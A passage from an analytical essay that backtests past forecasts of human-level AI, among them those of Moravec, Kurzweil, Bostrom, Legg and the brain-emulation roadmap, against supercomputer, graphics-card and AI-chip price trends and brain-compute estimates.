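TOP500 (2002), a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, put Japan's new Earth Simulator at 35.9 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The runner-up, the American ASCI White, reached 7.2 × 10¹². Both speeds were measured on Linpack, a test program that solves a large system of linear equations using 64-bit arithmetic. Makers also quote a theoretical peak, which assumes that every part of the machine is always busy. TOP500 lists ASCI White, installed in 2000, with a peak of 12.3 × 10¹². Supercomputers therefore first passed 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2000 by theoretical peak and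 in 2002 by measured speed.

Moravec's date was for a machine costing $10 million, so neither machine settles whether he was right. Virginia Tech built one for less than that in 2003 by connecting 1,100 Apple desktop computers, each with two processors. TOP500 (2003) measured the cluster at 10.28 × 10¹² FLOP/s, making it the third system ever to exceed 10¹³. It cost $5.2 million, according to R&D World's *Virginia Tech Builds 10 TeraFlop Computer* (2003), less than a tenth of the average for comparable systems. Moravec later gave the date as 2004 and the price as about $6 million, but the cluster he described matches TOP500's entry for 2003.

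Moravec's supercomputer arrived about six years before his deadline, at half the price. The cost of a given speed fell about 5,000-fold in the 14 years between the prize-winning machine of 1989 and the Virginia Tech cluster, which means that computing per dollar doubled every 14 months instead of every 18. The true rate was probably a little slower, because computers run faster on Linpack than on the real scientific problems that the prize required.

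The date for the $1,000 machine depends on which operations count. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card for video games, went on sale in March 2017 for $699, leaving $300 for the rest of a basic computer. Its theoretical peak was about 11 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Data-centre chips cost more for the same speed, so they reached 10¹³ FLOP/s for $1,000 later. Carlsmith's figures for the V100 chip imply that level by 2020. Epoch AI's 16-bit price trend, extrapolated back from the end of 2025, also reaches it in 2020.

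In 64-bit arithmetic, which TOP500 uses, the 2017 graphics card was about thirty times slower and fell far short of 10¹³. But a fair test of Moravec's forecast shouldn't require that much precision, because his figure for the brain came from detecting edges and motion in images, which programs can do with much shorter numbers.

Moravec himself used yet another unit. In passages of *Mind Children* that readers copied to biblio-excerptise, he measured a computer by how unpredictable its instructions were, as he had in the 1976 essay. By 1991 he described the brain estimate simply as ten trillion arithmetic operations per second. Grace's conversion from instructions to floating-point calculations would lower the target to about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and both machines would have arrived even earlier.

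Measured by theoretical peak 32-bit operations, the $1,000 computer Moravec predicted went on sale 13 years before his deadline. His hardware forecast was too cautious at both budgets.

### One book, several dates

The table lists the dates different readers could take from the book and from Moravec's later descriptions of it. The last two rows use the loose and strict definitions of human-level AI given earlier.

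| Forecast | Budget | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ operations per second | $10 million | before 2010 | 2003 |
| 10¹³ operations per second | $10,000 | about 2020 or 2030 | between 2003 and 2017 |
| 10¹³ operations per second | $1,000 | by 2030 | 2017, in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Human equivalence | a personal computer | 2028 | loose definition: 2023 to 2026, in data centres; strict definition: not yet |
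| Robots with human intelligence are common | none given | 2038 | not yet |

The book's forecast of human-level AI was at least 13 years too early if its date was 2010. If the date was 2028, the forecast was two to five years too late by the loose definition, and nobody can score it by the strict definition until 2028. The two dates differ only because they assume different budgets; Moravec used the same brain estimate and price trend for both.

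On the later reading, Moravec was closer on the year than on the kind of computer. He expected humanlike performance from a machine that one person could own, but the systems that met the loose definition run in data centres, on hardware far beyond a personal budget. He also wanted robots that could see and move as well as people, which neither definition requires.

Robots were the first part of the forecast to go wrong. In the 1998 preface, Moravec thought his short-term predictions had held up well with one big exception, the lack of mobile robots to help around the house. In 1988 several small companies were making cleaning, security and transport robots that followed walls and special markers. He had hoped these would lead to robots that could perceive their surroundings and roam freely, but too few customers bought the early robots, and the companies folded. Computing power had by then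 grown faster than he expected, so a lack of it does not explain the delay.

A backtest of *Mind Children* should use the budget that Moravec chose for humanlike machines, the price of a personal computer. The later dates that go with this budget were on record long before 2010, so they weren't invented to explain why that year passed without human-level AI. Kirkus Reviews quoted the fifty-year forecast in 1988, and Moravec repeated the forty-year one in 1998. Amol Mali, in August 1995 notes that also appear in biblio-excerptise, took the book to predict humanlike robots by 2038 and thought that even this was a dream.

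## The 1995 run: supercomputers by 2008, cheap machines in the 2020s

Moravec revised his forecast because AI researchers' computers began to get faster after 1990. The journal received the new version, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, in December 1997. He later summarized his new prediction as 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000 by about 2030. That required a hundred times as much computing per dollar as the $10,000 machine he remembered forecasting in the 1980s, but prices had been falling faster in the 1990s, so the date hardly moved.

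A strict backtest for 1995 can't use Moravec's brain estimate, which dates from 1997. The calculations below therefore start from 1995 prices and include estimates already in print by then, as well as Moravec's.

### Scaling up the retina

The starting point was the same as in 1988. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, treats the retina as a million detectors, one for each fibre of the optic nerve. Each checks one patch of the image for an edge or a movement about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes

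10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be about 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying the two gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The tenfold rise since *Mind Children* comes entirely from the factor of 100,000. Moravec switched from neuron count to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He argued that two small neurons take the same materials and energy as one twice as large, so evolution should have maximised computing per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells.

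The volume of the retina is uncertain. Moravec describes it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. At that maximum size, it would be a 30,000th of the brain's volume. He later puts the retina's processing circuitry at 0.02 grams and the brain at 75,000 times as heavy, in a version quoted on the website of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. He still rounds his estimate of the brain's computing power to 100 million MIPS.

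Anders Sandberg, commenting in the same discussion as Hanson, doubted that the retina could stand for the rest of the brain, since it is flat, highly optimised and unusually regular. He also preferred to count neurons, which gave him a brain-to-retina ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small, but a lower ratio means that it was too large. His alternative calculation did give a higher figure. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of neurons, each connected to 1% of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. At 100 spikes per second and one instruction per spike, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second. Moravec replied that the number of switching events is a poor measure of useful computation, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

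Moravec thought chess supported his own estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. A chess program on an ordinary computer used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to 3.2 × 10¹² instructions per second, though its general-purpose processors managed only about 10⁹. The chess figure is about a thirtieth of Moravec's brain estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two players about equal.

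This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The 1988 brain estimate implies an efficiency of about a third and Sandberg's implies about one in 3,000, and someone who believed either estimate could have called the result plausible too. The comparison also depends on how good chess programs were in 1997. A better program could have matched Kasparov with less computation, and the same reasoning would then have suggested a smaller figure for the brain.

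A second check used memory. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses stores one byte, the brain has one byte for every instruction per second, which is roughly the ratio that computers had kept throughout their history. But Moravec pointed out that computers have this ratio because people want machines that respond at human speed, and that audio processors and data archives have very different ratios.

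His record of robot vision is more persuasive. Programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, track complicated grey patches at 10, and follow roads at 100. He expected 1,000 MIPS to give a robot a coarse sense of three-dimensional space, and 10,000 to let it find objects in clutter. This is good evidence that more computing had allowed robots to do more. But the list stops at a ten-thousandth of the brain estimate, so it can't show how much computing human ability would need.

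### Other estimates of the decade

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. He considered counting synapse operations and also worked from the brain's energy use. The physicist Frank Tipler wrote about the question in the early 1990s. According to a post in *evolution of computer power/cost* (db, 2009), a calculator forum discussion, Tipler put the brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s and expected machines to match its speed and memory by 2030.

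Kurzweil published a higher figure in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Another reader in the same discussion copied out the calculation, which multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil called this "conservatively high" and noted that other estimates were one to three orders of magnitude lower.

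In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the low end of his range and 10¹⁷, enough to simulate every neuron individually, as the high end.

The estimates differ largely because Moravec and Kurzweil assumed different kinds of program. Moravec's figure amounts to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he accepted was probably too few to simulate one. He was estimating the computing power needed by very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Kurzweil, according to the Foresight Institute, assumed that engineers would have to copy the brain's circuits at a fairly low level.

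Bostrom saw a problem with the lower figure. Engineers might eventually learn to do a neuron's work in 1,000 instructions per second, but perhaps only after they had a working artificial brain to optimise. The first human-level system would then need far more computing power than later ones. If so, a forecast should use an estimate for inefficient early software, and Moravec's figure would give too early a date even if it is correct for the best possible program.

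### Dates from 1995 prices

Moravec wrote that computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. A forecaster in 1995 could have defended any of the three rates.

An Apple PowerMac cost about $3,000 in 1995 and ran at about 160 MIPS, so $1,000 bought roughly 50 MIPS. Moravec says the largest supercomputers ran at 10⁹ calculations per second in 1990 and 10¹² when he wrote. Assuming steady growth between those figures, the largest machine of 1995 ran at about 1.4 × 10¹¹ calculations per second. The table gives crossing dates for doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months, in that order. The actual supercomputer dates are based on measured speeds in the TOP500 ranking.

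| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Largest supercomputer: forecast | Actual | $1,000 machine: forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Merkle's low end, Tipler) | 2001 / 2004 / 2007 | 2002 | 2013 / 2021 / 2030 | 2017 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, Bostrom's low end) | 2004 / 2009 / 2014 | 2005 | 2016 / 2026 / 2037 | 2020 to 2026 |
| 10¹⁶ (Merkle's high end, Sandberg) | 2011 / 2019 / 2027 | 2011 | 2023 / 2036 / 2050 | not yet |
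| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 2012 / 2021 / 2029 | 2013 | 2024 / 2038 / 2052 | not yet |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's high end) | 2014 / 2024 / 2034 | 2018 | 2026 / 2041 / 2057 | not yet |

The starting price for the cheap machine is uncertain. On the web page for his book, Moravec says personal computers costing a few thousand dollars ran at 30 MIPS in 1995. That is closer to 10 MIPS per $1,000, which would make the dates in the fourth column two to five years later.

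Moravec's own dates were later than his trend implied. He wrote that the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, and that their successors "a decade hence", by about 2008, would be more than powerful enough. He expected $1,000 machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s, and home computers to have it before 2030. He said this followed from "the present rate", but that rate was a doubling every 12 months, which gives 2016. The 2020s fit a doubling time of 18 months, and the extra years ended up helping his forecast. He didn't explain the difference.

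IBM's Blue Gene/L, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the first half of 2005, three years before Moravec's deadline. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom expected Blue Gene to exceed a billion MIPS, or 10¹⁵ instructions per second, around 2005, but no supercomputer reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s until 2008.

The largest supercomputers kept close to the 12-month trend until about 2013, partly because governments spent more on them. A forecast based only on price trends would not have included this increase in spending. In 1998, Moravec wrote of machines costing tens of millions of dollars, whereas Fugaku cost about a billion in 2020.

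The arrival of the $1,000 machine is harder to date, for the same reason as with *Mind Children*. In September 2020 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 3080, at $699. Its theoretical peak was about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, or 100 million MIPS by Grace's conversion. Epoch AI's price trend for data-centre chips reaches the higher threshold of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for $1,000 in the first half of 2026, in 16-bit arithmetic. Both dates are in the decade Moravec named.

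Many people in the chip industry had expected progress to stop well before then. In 1996 newspapers and scientific magazines carried warnings that it might end within a decade, because a new factory cost a billion dollars and transistors were becoming too small to work properly. Moravec replied that engineers had written much the same in the mid-1970s, and that chips had then improved even faster. He thought existing methods would last another decade and that components based on quantum interference would gradually take over. Manufacturers kept shrinking ordinary transistors and didn't need the new components.

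AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) found that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, doubling every 14 or 15 months. At that rate, the $1,000 machine would arrive in 2020. But the page also reports that recent growth was much slower, at tenfold every 10 to 16 years. A forecaster who assumed a 12-month doubling until the 2020s would have been wrong about both hardware prices and AI.

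Moravec justified his $1,000 budget by saying that humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people. But $1,000 spread over three years of continuous use is about four cents an hour, far less than people cost. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* calculated in 2015 that enough computing to match Moravec's estimate for the brain cost about $3 an hour. By that estimate, the hardware was already cheaper than most workers in rich countries, several years before the date he forecast.

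### Dates for AI itself

Forecasters of the 1990s treated hardware as the main constraint, but most of them gave a later date for AI than for the hardware. Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing to match the brain by about 2020 and machines to reach human level in 2029. The 2029 date was thirty years away when he gave it, which fits Platt's law, a half-serious rule about AI forecasts. The 2020 date was wrong, since $1,000 of data-centre chips at the end of 2025 was still more than 200 times too slow by his own estimate of the brain's computing speed.

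Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. According to the entry on him in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of AI predictions, he expected the hardware between 2004 and 2024. He also thought scientists might understand the basic principles of the brain well enough within about fifteen years. His hardware dates hold up, since he gave 2015 or 2024 for 10¹⁷ operations per second, depending on the doubling time, and supercomputers reached that speed in 2018.

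In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware and referred to Moravec's work, but he didn't choose an estimate of the brain's computing power or a budget, so there is no calculation to check. He also considered that single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, which could leave computers ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. With an 18-month doubling time, closing that gap would take 50 years and end well after 2030.

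Moravec's paper is vaguer about AI than about hardware. He compared progress to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within half a century, by about 2048, when machines could "interact as intelligently as any human on any subject". In the commentary that followed, he wrote of working patiently "towards AI around 2020".

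The 2020 date was too early by both the loose and strict definitions of human-level AI. By the loose definition, it was three to six years too early, so "the 2020s" was right. By the strict definition, the 2048 date could still prove right. AI also gained abilities in a different order from the one he expected. It can now talk about almost any subject, but robots still lack an ordinary person's dexterity.

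### Whose computer sets the pace

The table has two sets of dates because Moravec had to choose which computer to compare with the brain, a choice Hanson pressed him on. With Moravec's brain estimate and an 18-month doubling time, the largest supercomputer matches the brain in 2009, and the $1,000 machine does so 17 years later, in 2026.

Moravec thought that if 1% of AI laboratories got everyone else's computers, the political fallout would probably cost the field 90% of its funding. Hanson pointed out that, under Moravec's assumptions, the plan would still work, because if 1% of the researchers kept 10% of the money, each would have ten times as much computing. He asked whether Moravec would support such a cut.

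Moravec believed that a lack of computing power was holding researchers back at the time, and that software would improve along with hardware as many people experimented on better machines. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if someone dumped "100 Teraops" (10¹⁴ operations per second, exactly his estimate for the brain) on a few researchers overnight, so he didn't expect a brain's worth of hardware to produce human-level AI immediately.

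Moravec expected the experiments to succeed in time because evolution had produced intelligence in at most 10¹⁸ survival experiments, counting all the failures, and engineers had already covered much of the same ground. Hanson objected that Moravec gave no rule for the rate of trials. He pointed out that if adding researchers never reduced their individual productivity, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody believes that, so the forecast needs a rule for the rate of trials, which the hardware calculation doesn't supply.

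Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, made a broader objection in the same discussion. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its computers would perform, and little had come of it. Duch argued that AI needed the right structure as well as speed, and that researchers still didn't know how to represent complex knowledge or common sense. Moravec answered that nobody expects a mouse to think like a person, even though a human brain is only about a thousand times larger than a mouse's. AI researchers, he said, had been trying to match people with computers a hundred million times too weak. This is a good explanation for why AI had failed so far, but it doesn't show that AI would succeed once computers were powerful enough.

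Another commenter, David Villa, asked why nobody would spend $20 million on a supercomputer to prove that human-level AI was possible. He suggested that slightly more money might produce something smarter than people, which could then help build cheaper and better successors. Moravec thought it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that almost nobody with that much money expected a return. He compared AI to atomic physics before the Second World War, which had little support until the bomb made governments take an interest. He allowed that "Microsoft or someone else" might decide to give its researchers much more computing power. Microsoft began to do something like this in 2019, when it invested a billion dollars in OpenAI.

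Moravec's own account of how robots would learn gives a stronger reason to spend the money. He expected manufacturers to use big computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to process large sets of training examples under human supervision. They would then copy the results into every robot, much as customers in the 1990s bought speech recognition software that was already trained. This is close to how companies now build AI systems. Copying also weakens his case for waiting until a machine cost $1,000, because a company can run the trained software as an artificial worker on every computer it has and spread the cost of training over all of them.

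Moravec never turned the factory computer into a training anchor. He didn't say how long it would have to run or when a manufacturer could afford one. If the robot's computer matches the brain at 10¹⁴ operations per second, the factory's runs at 10¹⁷ and performs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. That is three times the total for a human lifetime at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. With an 18-month doubling time, the largest supercomputer in the table reaches 10¹⁷ in 2024, in the middle of the period when AI met the loose definition. Moravec shouldn't be credited with that date, because his factor of 1,000 was a guess about how much bigger a factory's computer could be than a robot's, and he didn't estimate how much computing the learning would take.

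## The 2010 run: the hardware had arrived and the AI had not

Moravec expected supercomputers to match the brain by about 2008, and by his estimate of the brain's speed they did so three years early. In autumn 2009 the fastest computer was about 17 times as fast as that estimate, but there was still no sign of human-level AI. That October Shane Legg, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind a year later, gave a talk on machine intelligence in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) reports that one of his examples of progress was a general learning program that could pick up tic-tac-toe, simple mazes and Pac-Man, and was starting on checkers.

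### Which estimates the machines had passed

Blue Gene/L led the supercomputer rankings from 2005 to 2007, as its speed rose from 1.4 × 10¹⁴ to 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, became the first machine to pass 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in June 2008, and Jaguar, at Oak Ridge, reached 1.75 × 10¹⁵ in November 2009 (TOP500, 2009). A year later, China's Tianhe-1A took the lead with 2.57 × 10¹⁵ (TOP500, *November 2010*, 2010). By then, seven of the ten fastest machines ran at 10¹⁵ or more (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2010).

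*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) collected the brain-compute estimates then in print. By the end of 2010, supercomputers had passed Moravec's 10¹⁴. Tianhe-1A had also passed Merkle's central figure of 2 × 10¹⁵, while Jaguar fell just short of it. Kurzweil's estimate was 10¹⁶ by 2005, and supercomputers reached that level in 2011. They reached Bostrom's 10¹⁷ in 2018 and, in 2024, the 1.2 × 10¹⁸ estimated for a simulation that divides every neuron into 10,000 compartments.

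A few estimates were far higher. Thagard suggested that individual protein molecules might do some of the brain's computing, which would raise the total to 10²³. Tuszynski got 10²⁸ by counting the components of microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells, and no computer has come close to either figure.

### Copying a brain instead of designing one

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote about whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building a software model that behaves as that brain would. The approach appeals to forecasters because it doesn't require anyone to discover how intelligence works. Engineers need to know what the brain's parts do and how they connect, and if the model is faithful enough, it will be intelligent.

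The amount of computing depends on how much detail the model needs. The roadmap has eleven levels, and for the two most abstract, including conventional AI programs, it has question marks in place of numbers. The next three have figures:

- **Groups of neurons:** 10¹³ connections between groups, each needing one calculation 100 times a second, make 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
- **Individual spiking neurons:** 10¹⁵ connections need ten calculations each, 1,000 times a second. The roadmap gives the total as 10¹⁸, although these numbers multiply to 10¹⁹.
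- **Electrical activity within neurons:** 10¹⁵ compartments need 1,000 calculations each, 10,000 times a second, for a total of 10²².

Most participants in a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought that a brain emulation would have to model spiking neurons, the cells' electrical activity, or both that activity and the cells' chemistry. Including the chemistry takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated dates from two price trends. Speed per dollar rose tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary retail computers. The table applies their formulas to four requirements. The row for 10¹⁶ doesn't correspond to any of their levels.

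| Requirement (FLOP/s) | $100 million supercomputer: projection | Fastest supercomputer: actual | $1 million, supercomputer trend | $1 million, retail trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2008 | 2015 | 2023 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2011 | 2011 | 2019 | 2030 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 | 2042 |
| 10²² | 2033 | not yet | 2041 | 2068 |

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gives the dates in the second column for a budget of $1 million, which must be a mistake. Its supercomputer formula starts from Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million, and gives those dates only for a machine at that price. They also advise subtracting 11.1 years for a project with $1 billion, which would have put a 10¹⁸ FLOP/s machine on sale around 2008, when the record was 10¹⁵. Grace later repeated the 2019 date with the $1 million label, but by the formula $1 million buys 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2026.

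A forecaster who started the supercomputer trend from Tianhe-1A in November 2010 would have got the slightly later dates of 2013 for 10¹⁶, 2020 for 10¹⁸ and 2035 for 10²². The forecaster hardly needed the trend for the first date, since The Kurzweil Library's *China rocks Top 500 supercomputer list* (2010) mentions American machines of 1 × 10¹⁶ and 2 × 10¹⁶ planned for 2012. Japan's K computer reached 10¹⁶ before them, in November 2011. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, passed 10¹⁸ in 2022.

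These dates look good partly because budgets grew. Sandberg and Bostrom had no record of supercomputer prices over time, so they measured how quickly the top machines got faster and assumed that speed per dollar rose at the same rate. But Frontier cost about $600 million, six times as much as Roadrunner. Its speed per dollar was about 180 times higher, or a tenfold increase every 6.2 years. That is close to the retail trend, which they had included as the cautious option.

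AI chips improved faster, if we count the 16-bit operations they specialise in. Extending Epoch AI's price trend backwards from 2025 gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for $1 million in about 2015 and 10¹⁶ in about 2020, almost exactly matching the supercomputer formula. Extending it forwards gives 10¹⁸ around the start of 2032, about six years later than the formula. At the end-2025 price, chips providing 10²² FLOP/s would cost $114 billion.

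Nobody has emulated a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling electrical activity is enough. Sandberg later simulated many possible futures in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), varying the assumptions about computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience. He found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, and in some simulations something other than computing held it up.

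### What to do about a missed date

Someone who predicted human-level AI as soon as any computer reached Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ would have expected it in 2005. By 2010, they would have had to decide what to change in their forecast.

One option was to admit that the prediction had failed. This would give no new date, but it could rule out some views about how much hardware matters. Grace argues that if we were sure hardware had passed the human level without incident, we could reject the idea that hardware is overwhelmingly important. In 2010 nobody could be sure of that, because estimates of the brain's computing power were so uncertain. Hardly anyone had tried to build AI on the fastest machines. Neuroscientists had used several of them for simulations, but Blue Gene/L and Roadrunner belonged to weapons laboratories. The failure therefore counts against anyone who expected AI as soon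 as the hardware existed somewhere, but much less against Moravec, who had said that nobody would waste such machines on it.

Forecasters could also raise the brain estimate. Each extra factor of ten adds about four to six years, so replacing 10¹⁴ with 10¹⁸ moves the supercomputer date from 2005 to about 2020. The higher figure was already in print, and the workshop had biological reasons for it. But it is an estimate of the compute needed to emulate a brain, whereas Moravec was estimating the compute needed to match a brain's performance. A forecaster who had always used the emulation figure could defend it in 2010, but one who switched to it after 2005 because no AI had appeared was choosing the input to fit the outcome. Published estimates went as high as 10²⁸, so that forecaster could keep raising the figure for decades.

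Waiting for cheaper machines was easier to justify, because Moravec had settled on a $1,000 computer before any supercomputer reached his estimate. The roadmap's formulas give 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000 in 2022 on the supercomputer trend and in 2036 on the retail trend. Moravec revised his own forecast in 2009 (quoted by Grace). He thought that costs had been falling more slowly since 1990 and that a home computer now ran at about 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of his brain estimate. He expected closing the gap to take another 20 or 30 years, which implies a date between 2029 and 2039. In 1997 he had said the 2020s.

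This revision made his hardware forecast worse, because a graphics card reached his brain estimate in 2020. In 2009, Legg wrote that a personal computer with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10¹³ FLOP/s when multiplying matrices. That was already a third of Moravec's brain estimate in the same units.

In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom also mention a debate over whether to count graphics cards, at around 20 cents per billion FLOP/s. That is about 1/2,000 of the price in their retail formula, and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have cost $200,000 in 2008. A forecaster in 2010 had some reason to count graphics cards, because researchers were already using them to train neural networks, in one case about a hundred times faster than on ordinary processors.

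The last option was to keep the hardware date and add time for software. Almost everyone agreed that software would take time, but price trends can't tell you how much. Kurzweil left nine years between his hardware date of 2020 and his AI date of 2029. Adding nine years to 2005 would have given 2014, which was too early by any definition. A forecaster in 2010 could justify a delay but had to guess its length. (The computing needed to train a system, which data from 2010 could also have been used to estimate, is a separate calculation.)

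### Legg's distribution

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that computing power probably wasn't the obstacle any more. He thought the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms, though more computing power would help people search for them and make do with inefficient ones.

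He was optimistic about the search partly because he had learned that year that the brain seems to learn from rewards in much the same way as a family of algorithms computer scientists already used. Leading researchers told him they would understand the brain's reward learning system within ten years. The cortex was much harder, and Legg didn't expect neuroscience to help with it for at least five years. But he guessed that within ten, machine learning would produce generative models powerful enough to do what the cortex does. That guess looks good now, since large language models are generative models and GPT-3 came out in 2020.

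The neuroscience can't be where the date came from, though. Legg had been predicting 2025 for ten years by then.

In the comments under the post, Carl Shulman objected to the 90% range. He argued that other people with similar abilities and knowledge had very different expectations, and that Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. One was Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he conceded that they were probably a biased sample. He also thought Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, was unlikely to help much with AI. This doesn't really answer Shulman's objection, because a small group of like-minded people can all be overconfident. In 2011 Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and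 a 90% chance by 2050.

His hardware forecast was a little too optimistic. The record in 2020 was about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and supercomputers reached 10¹⁸ two years later than he forecast. El Capitan, the fastest machine of 2024, runs at less than 2 × 10¹⁸, so a supercomputer is unlikely to reach 10²⁰ by 2030 in the 64-bit arithmetic used for the rankings. In 16-bit arithmetic, $1.1 billion worth of AI chips could reach 10²⁰ at the end of 2025.

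At the London talk, Legg had also described how human-level AI might come about. Many groups would develop brain-like systems on desktop computers running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and those with promising results would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster. He expected this in the early 2020s. Desktops that fast are behind his schedule, since data-centre chips with that speed still cost about $11,000 at the end of 2025. But he was right that groups with promising results would get access to enormous computers.

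Legg's most likely year was about right under the loose definition of human-level AI. AI that meets the strict definition would still fall within his range if it arrived by 2036.

Legg himself doesn't say that it has happened. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026 he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with the *Financial Times*. He doubted that GPT-6 Astra met even OpenAI's definition of AGI, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. Legg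 co-directs an institute whose launch essay acknowledges that current systems fail at some basic tasks but expects "those gaps to be closed soon" (quoted in Constantin, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, 2026).

In 2009 Legg joked that when human-level AI arrived, sceptics would deny it. He and others now say that it hasn't arrived.

### Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil didn't change his date. When O'Keefe (2013) asked him in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, Kurzweil answered that he had "consistently said 2029" and that hardware and software were both improving exponentially.

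Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he wrote that the resolution of brain scans and the amount of brain data were doubling every year. Predicting a date from that trend would also require a target. For hardware, he had an estimate of the brain's computing speed. There seems to have been no clear equivalent for scans, since nobody knew how much data would be enough to understand a brain.

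As of 2026, Kurzweil's date has held up better than his reasons for it. He was confident that researchers would have reverse-engineered the brain by 2029, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Developers instead built the systems that meet the loose definition by training neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data, without first reverse-engineering the brain. Hardware is also far behind his forecast. In the mid-2000s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2029, but Epoch AI's trend implies less than 1/20,000 of that.

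Under the loose definition, 2029 was three to six years too late, while under the strict one the forecast could still come true within three years, or perhaps longer by Kurzweil's own standards. In 2010 he graded 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct or "essentially correct", and he included in the latter some things that were still a few years away. He argued that he had made the predictions for whole decades. With the same allowance, human-level AI in the early 2030s would still count as a success.

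### A simulated human brain in ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, was already building detailed brain simulations on a supercomputer. His Blue Brain Project aimed to create a biologically accurate software copy of the human brain. In 2006, he said in Boston University's *Mind over matter* that the project "may not be completed in our lifetime" and would probably outlive everyone working on it. But in July 2009 he told a TED conference that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years."

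Faster computers can't explain such a large change, because the top supercomputer was only about four times as fast in 2009 as in 2006. The level of detail Markram wanted needed at least 10²² FLOP/s by the roadmap's figures, and even the optimistic supercomputer trend didn't reach that until the 2030s. So a forecaster in 2009 could have rejected his date using the brain-compute method alone. The ten years ended in 2019, and no one had simulated a human brain. The Human Brain Project, a large European programme that Markram helped to start in 2013, ended in 2023 without simulating one either.

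### What a brain cost by the hour in 2015

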